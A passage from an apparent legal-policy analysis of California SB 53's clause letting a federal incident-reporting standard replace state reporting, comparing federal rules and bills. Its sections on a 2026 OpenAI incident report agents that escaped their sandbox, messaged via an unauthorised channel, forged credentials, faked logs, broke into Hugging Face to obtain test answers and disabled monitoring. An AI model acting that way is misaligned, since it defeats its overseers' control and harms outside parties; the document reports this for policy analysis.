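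However, neither the committee's analysis nor the Governor's statements credit OpenAI with the clause. Newsom had shown an interest in federal standards before the letter. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress", and pointed to federal guidance then under development. The clause could have come from his office, from legislators or from several sources.

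There is no sign that the wider industry asked for the same thing. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the September committee analysis quotes their joint letter. In the quoted passages, they asked for more flexible incident deadlines and a 60-day period to correct violations, among other changes, but not for a federal substitute.

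Anthropic told the committee that it would ideally like the federal government to regulate frontier AI safety, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Because there were no federal rules, it supported SB 53.

### The case against the request

*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a newsletter essay published in the week after 29 August, criticizes OpenAI's letter at length. Several passages that it presents as quotations do not appear in the letter, so it is an unreliable guide to Lehane's wording. Its main objections still apply to what he asked for, but it does not discuss the clause that the Legislature adopted.

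The essay centres on the difference between harmonisation and substitution. Under harmonisation, governments align definitions and reduce duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its own power to enforce. Under substitution, following one set of rules automatically counts as following another. Lehane described his proposal as harmonisation, but nomadsvagabonds argued that it was substitution and would leave California unable to enforce its own standards.

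The writer also objected to the particular substitutes. The EU code and CAISI agreements were both voluntary. The EU code focused on informing regulators and customers, whereas SB 53 required developers to publish their safety practices. CAISI agreements dealt mainly with national security, might involve classified results and were not enforceable under California law. The enacted text meets most of these objections by excluding the EU code, requiring comparable reporting standards and keeping the publication duties.

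Another objection was that OpenAI wanted California to defer to a comprehensive federal framework that did not exist. The clause addresses this by keeping the state duty in force until Cal OES designates a federal standard. OpenAI might reply that developers face two sets of obligations in the meantime, but the alternative would excuse them from state reporting before an equivalent federal rule had replaced it.

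The objection to substitution still partly holds. Deemed compliance is substitution by the essay's definition. California can still enforce the federal standard, but it may lack the information to do so because incident reports need not go to the state.

The essay's argument about state responsibility also still holds. The essay accepted that California should not run tests that depend on classified intelligence, but said the state had both the capacity and the responsibility to require reports of critical incidents. Incident reporting is the only area where the enacted clause lets a federal standard replace the state's rules.

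The clause only partly resolves the concern about voluntary standards, because Cal OES can designate a federal guidance document, and a developer that chooses to follow it can later withdraw.

### Newsom's signing message

Newsom (2025) explained the clause to the State Senate in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", further action would be necessary to align the state and federal rules so that businesses would not face duplicative or conflicting requirements. He said that SB 53 fulfilled this obligation by authorising a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting.

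He encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards and to align state law with them if further clarification was needed, "while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". This leaves legislators to decide on any alignment beyond incident reporting.

The Governor's signing message supports a strict reading of the clause, because a weaker federal standard would not "maintain" the state's protections. But the message does not settle how close a federal standard must be, because it only explains the bill, and the Legislature had already approved the words "substantially equivalent".

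### How OpenAI and Anthropic reacted

SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if "implemented correctly". He described harmonization as the most effective approach to AI safety. OpenAI welcomed the law for the same reason it had made its request, although the Legislature had granted only a small part of that request. In 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

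Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark emphasised the duties the law imposed. He praised its "meaningful transparency requirements" and its lack of prescriptive technical mandates.

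## When is a federal standard "substantially equivalent"?

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent". Cal OES would have to decide what the phrase means when it first considered a federal standard, and a court could later disagree. Subdivision (h), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does limit the comparison to "standards or requirements for critical safety incident reporting", so good federal rules on testing models would not make up for weak rules on reporting.

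### What Cal OES would have to compare

California's reporting rules have six elements that a federal standard could match, exceed or fall short of.

| Element | California's rule | Example of a weaker federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers must report | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue | Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Which events they must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident, whether or not the developer has released the model | Only incidents involving released models |
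| What starts the clock | The developer's discovery of the incident | Senior managers' confirmation that the incident is serious |
| Deadlines | 15 days, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 30 days, with no emergency alert |
| Contents of the report | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Date and description only |
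| Who receives it | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | A private industry body |

If a federal rule applied only to large companies, a small frontier developer could declare that it would follow the rule, report nothing, and argue that it had met every requirement the rule imposed on it. Cal OES could prevent this by refusing to designate the rule, or perhaps by designating it only for the developers it covers.

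Subdivision (h) uses the term "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines. A federal rule that used a different term, such as "serious AI malfunctions", would therefore have to cover substantially the same events.

The deadline has two parts, and the act leaves some doubt about whether an emergency alert to law enforcement replaces the 15-day report. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports the reading that both are required, because it says developers would "still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES after alerting law enforcement. A federal standard with only one of these deadlines would be weaker in that respect.

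The required contents of a report are easier for a federal standard to match. For one item, the statute requires only a "short and plain statement". The committee described that item as "a detailed description of the event", but Cal OES would have to apply the statute.

Section 22757.13 also gives Cal OES duties, such as reviewing developers' reports and accepting reports from the public. A federal standard probably does not need to match these duties, because they are not reporting requirements for developers.

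### Differences that the statute allows

Subdivision (h) expressly allows three differences:

- The federal standard need not require reports to California.
- It may be stricter than California's rules, for example by setting a shorter deadline.
- It may be a guidance document that "states" standards, as well as a law that "imposes" them.

A federal standard can be equivalent without requiring reports to California, but it still matters who receives them. Cal OES could hardly call a federal document equivalent if it encouraged companies to share incident reports only with each other. The Legislature's findings, included in the AI law archive entry *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025), describe timely reporting "to the government" as essential, so that public authorities learn promptly of risks to public safety.

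Emergency alerts need a more careful comparison because California requires the developer to alert an authority appropriate to the incident, which could be a local police force. A federal office might be a poor substitute if it had no way to pass the warning to people who could respond.

### Two ways to read the phrase

An element-by-element reading requires the federal standard to come close to California's rules, or exceed them, on each of the six elements. The word "substantially" allows small shortfalls, so a 16-day deadline would probably pass. But Cal OES could not let strength in one element make up for a serious weakness in another.

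If "substantially equivalent" is read as an overall test, Cal OES would compare the federal and state rules as wholes. A short federal deadline could offset a narrower list of incidents, or a detailed federal report could offset a longer deadline.

The wording allows the overall reading, because "substantially equivalent" describes the federal standards or requirements together and the Legislature did not list elements that must each match. Federal rules will come from a different lawmaking process and are unlikely to follow California's closely, so a strict test could leave the clause unused and do little to advance the Governor's stated aim of sparing businesses from duplicative requirements.

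Other statutes use the same phrase, but they are an imperfect guide because equivalence depends on what an agency is comparing and why. Under the federal Fair Housing Act, for instance, the US housing department can certify a state agency to handle discrimination complaints only if it finds substantial equivalence in four areas: the rights the agency protects, its procedures, its remedies and the availability of judicial review. SB 53 has no such list, which a California court could treat as a sign that Cal OES has more freedom.

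The act's purpose favours the element-by-element reading, at least for which events a federal standard must cover. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that developers have to report. If a federal rule leaves out non-fatal injuries, the government will not learn about them sooner, and may not learn about them at all. Newsom's signing message also supports this reading.

Trade-offs between speed and detail are easier to justify. A report that arrives on day 20 and explains what went wrong may be more useful than a two-sentence report on day 15. Cal OES could reasonably allow modest trade-offs of this kind while rejecting any standard that omits a whole category of incident.

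### Can enforceability count?

Federal guidance does not bind developers on its own, so someone could argue that it is never equivalent to a legal duty. The Legislature's findings give this argument some support, because they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

However, subdivision (h) makes guidance documents eligible, and its reference to them would have no effect if only binding documents could qualify. Subdivision (i) also requires a developer to follow the guidance once it declares that it will.

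Enforceability can still count in a narrower way. The guidance must state a standard that is definite enough for a developer to fail. Compare two invented sentences:

- "Developers should consider reporting significant incidents where appropriate."
- "Developers should report any loss of control that injures a person within 15 days of discovering it."

Neither sentence is binding under federal law. The Attorney General could enforce the second sentence after a designation and a declaration, but would struggle to show a breach of the first.

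Cal OES would also find it hard to insist on strong federal inspection powers, because California has so few of its own. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This objection is about companies' compliance with their own published commitments, but the state would have to rely on much the same sources to discover an unreported incident.

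### Grading three invented standards

Assume that each of these standards is intended to reduce catastrophic risk and applies to every frontier developer. In each, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer must send California's four items to a federal agency. The standards differ as follows:

1. **Deaths-only rule:** developers must report within 72 hours, but only if an incident kills someone. There is no separate emergency alert.
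2. **30-day rule:** developers must report all four of California's kinds of incident and give the same 24-hour emergency alert, but they have 30 days to send the ordinary report.
3. **Voluntary guidance:** a federal agency advises developers to report all four kinds of incident, as well as any theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The deadlines are the same as California's.

| Standard | Element-by-element reading | Overall reading |
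|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only rule | Fails | Should fail, but the short deadline gives its supporters an argument |
| 30-day rule | Probably fails | Could pass |
| Voluntary guidance | Passes | Passes |

The deaths-only rule leaves out non-fatal injuries, property damage above $1 billion and models that deceive their developers. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and it injures 40 people but kills no one. California requires a report within 15 days, while the deaths-only rule requires none. In an emergency, the rule's 72-hour deadline is also longer than California's 24-hour one. On the overall reading, supporters could point out that the government would hear about deaths 12 days earlier, but this does little to make up for everything the rule leaves out.

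The two readings differ most clearly on the 30-day rule. It doubles the time allowed for an ordinary report, which is hard to treat as a small shortfall when the Legislature called timely reporting essential. On the overall reading, Cal OES could still argue for substantial equivalence because everything else matches and the emergency alert covers the most urgent cases. That argument would be stronger if the federal report also had to give the cause of the incident and the number of people harmed. On the element-by-element reading, this extra detail would not make up for the longer deadline.

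Although it is voluntary, the guidance has the best claim to designation of the three. It matches or exceeds California's rules on every element, and a developer that declared its intent to follow it would have to report even a harmless theft of model weights. But if the guidance advised reporting only "where practicable", a developer could follow it without reporting anything, and the guidance would fail on either reading.

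### How high is the bar?

Even on the strict reading, a federal standard has to match only what California requires. The September 2025 amendments reduced those requirements. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a useful test of the remaining requirements.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. The company had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks with some usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

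OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. According to OpenAI, the main cause was a research model that it never intended to release. Many copies of the model ran as separate agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents used a channel that OpenAI had not authorised to leave one another messages and share what they learned. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

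#### Did SB 53 require a report?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not fit these facts:

- **Access to model weights:** this requires death or bodily injury, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** the models did carry out a cyberattack and evade their developer's control, but the known harm is nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
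- **Loss of control:** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this too is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is much closer. It requires no injury or damage, but it has three conditions.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. There is good evidence that this happened. According to OpenAI's August account, the agents forged administrator credentials for an internal company service. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

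Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether models would deceive the company. The agents' unauthorised messages had also begun during training, before the July evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. KQED's summary of reportable incidents also omits deception, mentioning only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm.

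Third, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to judge. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can now evade technical controls and take dangerous actions without human direction. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI deactivated the research model afterwards. A break-in at one company does not necessarily show a material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

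Cal OES concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident involving them. That is true, but it does not answer the narrower question about deception. Cal OES official Jonathan Snow also gave the office's view on 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings.

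The facts now public support a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report. That argument depends almost entirely on the third condition. A cautious developer would have sent a report.

#### When would the clock have started?

If OpenAI did have to report, its deadline would depend on when it "discovered" the incident, another word that SB 53 leaves undefined. Several dates are possible:

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
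- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.
- **19 July:** a security alert led to an investigation.
- **20 July:** investigators connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The report would have been due on 4 August if the reporting period began on 20 July. If it began in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The July date is more plausible for the break-in itself, but the earlier signs might have started a separate reporting period for an incident of deception if they were serious enough.

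The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, adds to the uncertainty. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August account instead attributes the discovery to the company's own security alert.

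Cal OES would need to compare when each reporting period starts as carefully as how long it lasts. A federal standard with a ten-day limit could produce later reports than California's 15-day rule if the ten days did not start until senior managers had confirmed what happened.

#### What a federal standard could leave out

If Cal OES is right about the OpenAI incident, a federal standard could exclude similar break-ins and still be substantially equivalent. Such incidents are not rare. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of them triggered SB 53. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of those events was reportable under the loss-of-control category unless someone was hurt.

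A federal standard would have had to cover more to match the July 2025 version of the bill, which counted financial damage. Under that version, the cost to Hugging Face of investigating and repairing the break-in would probably have made the loss of control reportable.

The deception category still keeps the bar from being very low. A federal rule covering only actual harm would omit this category, which should rule out designation on the element-by-element reading. The omission could matter in practice. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's lawsuit refers to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI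 lab has identified.

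## Is there a federal standard that California could designate now?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal standard that California could designate. No federal law or regulation seems to require AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and existing federal guidance is too loose to replace California's rules. Members of Congress have proposed several reporting laws, but most would also preempt state rules. If one of those passed, there might be no state reporting duty left for a federal standard to replace.

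### Federal instruments in force

| Instrument | Law, regulation or guidance document? | Does it set incident-reporting standards? | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | None of these; each is an agreement with one company | No sign of any | Apparently not in full |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | Guidance | Only in general terms | Yes |
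| Executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI | An order to federal agencies | No sign of any | Yes |
| White House framework reported in August 2026 | Possibly guidance | No sign of any | Apparently not |

Congress wrote the federal cyber incident reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure, not for dangerous behaviour by AI models.

#### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is an office of the US Department of Commerce, which renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025 (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release for testing.

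These voluntary agreements cover testing, not incident reporting. CAISI also lacks a regulator's powers and resources. Its current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

CAISI could still publish general advice to all frontier developers on which incidents to report, to whom and by when, without needing a new law. That advice would be a guidance document under subdivision (h), so California could use it.

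#### NIST's guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is plainly guidance. It advises organisations to track incidents, respond to them and communicate them to the people affected. A 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests details that an incident report might record, such as the date, a description and the impact.

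Neither document calls for developers to report a defined set of incidents to a government body by a deadline. Organisations are largely free to set their own criteria. If Cal OES designated this guidance, a developer could adopt a policy of keeping incident records internally, follow it, and argue that it had met the standard. The guidance would therefore not be "substantially equivalent" on either reading of the term.

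The guidance might also fail the condition about purpose, because both documents cover a wide range of AI risks, including bias and privacy as well as dangerous weapons information. Cal OES could argue that the guidance is still partly intended to mitigate catastrophic risk, but the documents would still lack reporting standards.

#### The White House framework

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the technology policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the order as establishing a voluntary framework. Under it, certain frontier developers can share models with the federal government before release so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

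The framework reported in August appears to be part of the same effort. There is no sign that it specifies when developers should report an incident. The White House task force was still planning a process for incident reports in October, which suggests that the August framework did not contain one.

A secret standard would also be hard to designate. Cal OES could hardly justify the designation in a public rulemaking file if it could not release the standard's text, and the state's rules on incorporation by reference require a document to be available to the people it affects. The Attorney General would also have trouble enforcing it.

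The process the task force is designing could eventually qualify, depending largely on whether the government publishes it and whether it states definite duties. A private arrangement between defence officials and a few companies would not be enough.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has favoured voluntary arrangements with developers and a national policy that overrides many state AI laws. An executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Among other steps, it directed:

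- the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous;
- the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models;
- White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the administration's policy.

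The order listed subjects that the recommended legislation should leave to the states, such as child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The list did not include incident reporting by frontier developers.

An executive order cannot by itself repeal or override a state law. SB 53 would remain enforceable unless Congress displaced it, a court struck it down or a federal agency adopted a valid preemptive rule.

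The FCC proceeding has the most direct connection to California's clause. A federal reporting standard for AI models seems to be what Cal OES would look for, but the order called for one that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC adopted a valid preemptive standard, it could override the state duty before Cal OES compared the two. Developers and states could also dispute whether the FCC, which regulates communications, has the authority to adopt such a standard.

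The administration's preference for voluntary measures makes new federal guidance more likely than a new regulation. Guidance could still qualify for designation if it set specific reporting standards, but an administration that wants to keep burdens low might not write them.

### How preemption differs from deference

The federal compliance route is a form of deference, in which California chooses to accept a federal rule in place of its own. It differs from preemption, in which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution.

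| | Deference under subdivisions (h) to (j) | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Cal OES | Congress, or a federal agency acting within its powers |
| How strong the federal rule must be | Substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter | No minimum |
| Whether developers can choose | Yes, by declaring their intent | No |
| Whether breaking the federal rule violates SB 53 | Yes | No |
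| What happens if the federal rule becomes weaker | Cal OES must revoke the designation | The state duty stays displaced unless federal law changes |

If Congress required developers to report only fatal incidents, Cal OES would refuse to designate that law, and developers would have to follow both sets of rules. But if the law also preempted state incident reporting, developers would not have to report non-fatal injuries to either government.

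Congress can also displace state rules without replacing them. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that would not have created a federal incident-reporting duty. Legislators later proposed a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Congress can set a national minimum, called a "floor", without preempting stricter state rules. SB 53 would then remain in force, and Cal OES could decide whether the federal minimum was close enough to California's rules to designate.

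### Proposals for a federal reporting law

| Proposal | Reporting terms | Enforcement | Treatment of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft (June 2026) | Developers report to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; injunctions | Preempts laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years |
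| FRONTIER Act, a House bill (July 2026) | Developers report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; injunctions | Preempts state rules on incident reporting, transparency and audits, with no end date |
| Senate draft (reported in September 2026) | None reported | Power to block models judged unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
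| Anthropic's draft (published by Politico in October 2026) | Outside evaluators report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment | Power to block models in limited circumstances | Preempts some state AI laws |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill (2026) | Companies report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery | Not reported | Not reported |
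| SAFE AI Act, an outline for a House bill (November 2026) | Incident reporting required; deadlines not announced | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop dangerous models | Lets states adopt stronger protections |

#### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this draft in June. It came days after Trump's executive order on reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI describes the draft's reporting requirements as similar to those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and says the draft would give CAISI an "expanded, quasi-regulatory role".

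The draft's deadlines match California's, but its list of incidents differs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's in that it does not require actual harm. But it leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The draft also applies only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a narrower group than California covers.

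If Cal OES assessed this draft element by element, the missing deception category should rule it out. Supporters of the draft could argue for an overall assessment, in which the extra reports of stolen weights and lost control made up for the gap. The revenue threshold would be a smaller obstacle if Cal OES could limit the designation to match it.

The preemption clause could make that assessment unnecessary. Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize" rather than those it would "preempt". The distinction may matter politically, because the draft would turn much of SB 53 into national law, but it would matter less to Cal OES, which could not enforce the state's version of any rule that the clause covered.

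It is less certain how much of SB 53's reporting duty the clause covers. The draft would preempt laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but preserve laws on their use after release, and California's duty applies to both stages. A state rule about a model that escapes during internal testing looks like regulation of development, while a rule about a released model that injures a customer could count as regulation of use. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect state frontier laws such as SB 53 most, but notes that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

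Preemption would end three years after the draft became law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes no similar end date for the federal reporting duty. Once preemption ended, California could resume enforcing SB 53 if it were still on the books, and developers would owe reports to both governments. The federal compliance route might therefore be more useful at that point than during the first three years.

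#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into a separate bill and introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier.

The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), matches or exceeds California's reporting rules in almost every respect:

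- **Who reports:** every frontier developer, with no revenue threshold.
- **Which incidents:** the same four categories as in SB 53, but theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt.
- **When the clock starts:** when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.
- **Deadlines:** 72 hours for an ordinary report, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
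- **Contents:** the date, the reason the event qualifies, any link to internal use, and anything else that federal regulations require.
- **Who receives reports:** a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or a law enforcement agency in an emergency.

Cal OES would have to consider two small differences. The bill does not expressly require a "short and plain statement" of what happened, though it does require information relating to the incident. Its emergency alert must go to law enforcement, while California also allows alerts to other appropriate authorities. Neither seems large enough to prevent a designation.

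The bill would also have removed most of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the July incident, because loss of control would have required a report even if no one was injured. If the 72 hours had begun on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's website, interprets the bill as requiring a report whenever a model escapes its test environment. The essay still calls for Congress to define "loss of control", a term the bill leaves undefined.

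The fines also cover more developers than California's, because they can apply to any frontier developer that violates the reporting section, not only large ones.

On its reporting rules alone, then, the FRONTIER Act would be an excellent candidate for designation. But section 9 would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risks, or independent audits. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 as one of the laws this clause targets.

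California could try to argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill. If a court agreed, SB 53 would survive and Cal OES could designate the federal rules. The argument has two weaknesses: the clause bars states from enforcing covered laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors have said they intend it to cover SB 53. Congress could settle the matter by deleting or defining the word "new".

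##### Gaps in the replacement

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a way for developers to submit reports, but it does not delay preemption. For up to six months, California might be unable to enforce its 15-day duty while developers had nowhere to send the federal report. The duty to alert law enforcement within 24 hours would apply from the start.

Federal coverage could also shrink, because the Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the computing threshold that brings a developer under the act. This power is meant to keep the law focused on models that pose catastrophic risks as technology changes. If a higher threshold left too many developers outside the federal standard, California's clause could require Cal OES to revoke a designation, but section 9 would still prevent the state from covering those developers itself.

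*Congress moves at tech pace* also notes that the bill does not make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down those duties, the ban on state rules might survive. A court could infer that Congress would not have wanted that result, but an explicit provision in the bill would be safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the preemption clause has no expiry date.

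##### What California would still receive

California could still receive incident reports under federal preemption. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive them, and could then sue developers for violations. By contrast, Cal OES could designate a federal standard under which California receives no reports.

A state attorney general would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. If the US Attorney General sued a developer, the state could not start its own case against that developer over the same violation while the federal case was pending, and any existing state case would pause. California would also lose control over the content of the rules, since it would be enforcing a federal law that only Congress and the Commerce Department could change.

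#### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based partly on accounts from Senate aides. According to that report, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

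The senators had not published a text, and the reported terms do not include incident reporting. They also planned to override state AI laws. If the final bill overrode state reporting rules such as SB 53's without creating federal ones, Cal OES would have neither a state duty to enforce nor a federal standard to designate. The negotiators could avoid this by adding a federal reporting duty or by limiting which state laws the bill overrode.

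#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to members of Congress. The bill's main reporting provision, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), applies to independent evaluators that would register with the Commerce Department. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

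An evaluator's report differs from the incident report that California requires. An evaluator might identify a dangerous capability before any harm occurs, which an incident report cannot do. But if a model injured someone between assessments, that provision would not require the developer to tell the government, so it could not qualify for designation without a separate duty on developers to report incidents.

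The draft would also preempt some state AI laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates criticised the draft and that Anthropic said it would revise it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson described its proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The bill's effect on SB 53 will depend on the revised wording.

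#### The AI Incident Reporting Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a narrower bill on incident reporting. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

The bill's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but Cal OES would also need to know which incidents the bill covers and whether it requires faster alerts in emergencies. If the bill does not preempt state law, it could work well with the federal compliance route, which would spare developers from sending overlapping reports to the federal and state governments.

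The SAFE AI Act is the clearest example of a proposal that would leave the clause in use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the legislation would include mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for states to set their own safeguards.

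California could therefore keep its reporting duty. The three representatives were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so Cal OES had no detailed reporting rules to compare with California's.

### Which proposals would make the clause irrelevant?

If courts applied the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause as its sponsors intend, California could no longer enforce the reporting duty in section 22757.13, and developers would have no reason to declare that they were meeting it another way. The Great American AI Act draft would have much the same effect for three years, except on any part of the state duty that survived preemption because it counted as regulation of released models.

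The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft could also make the clause irrelevant, depending on which state laws their final versions displace. The SAFE AI Act would not. Moran's bill probably would not either unless it contains a preemption clause, because a developer can easily comply with both a seven-day federal deadline and a 15-day state one.

None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee earlier that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

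Congress might find it easier to require incident reporting on its own than to agree on a complete system of federal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because the blueprint's most important requirements depended on methods and documents that did not yet exist. The Institute's examples included evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, but not incident reports. The Commerce Department could start collecting reports once it had a clear definition of an incident, a deadline and a secure way to submit reports, much as California has done.

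## How have similar clauses worked in other laws?

No developer has yet used a clause like California's to replace a state AI incident report, and the New York and Illinois laws with similar clauses do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Older laws on cyberattacks, data breaches and corporate emissions offer some evidence of how such clauses work. Most of them cut duplicate work but ensure that the government accepting the substitute still receives the information. SB 53 does not ensure this. The final rule for the closest federal parallel has been pending since 2022.

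### New York and Illinois

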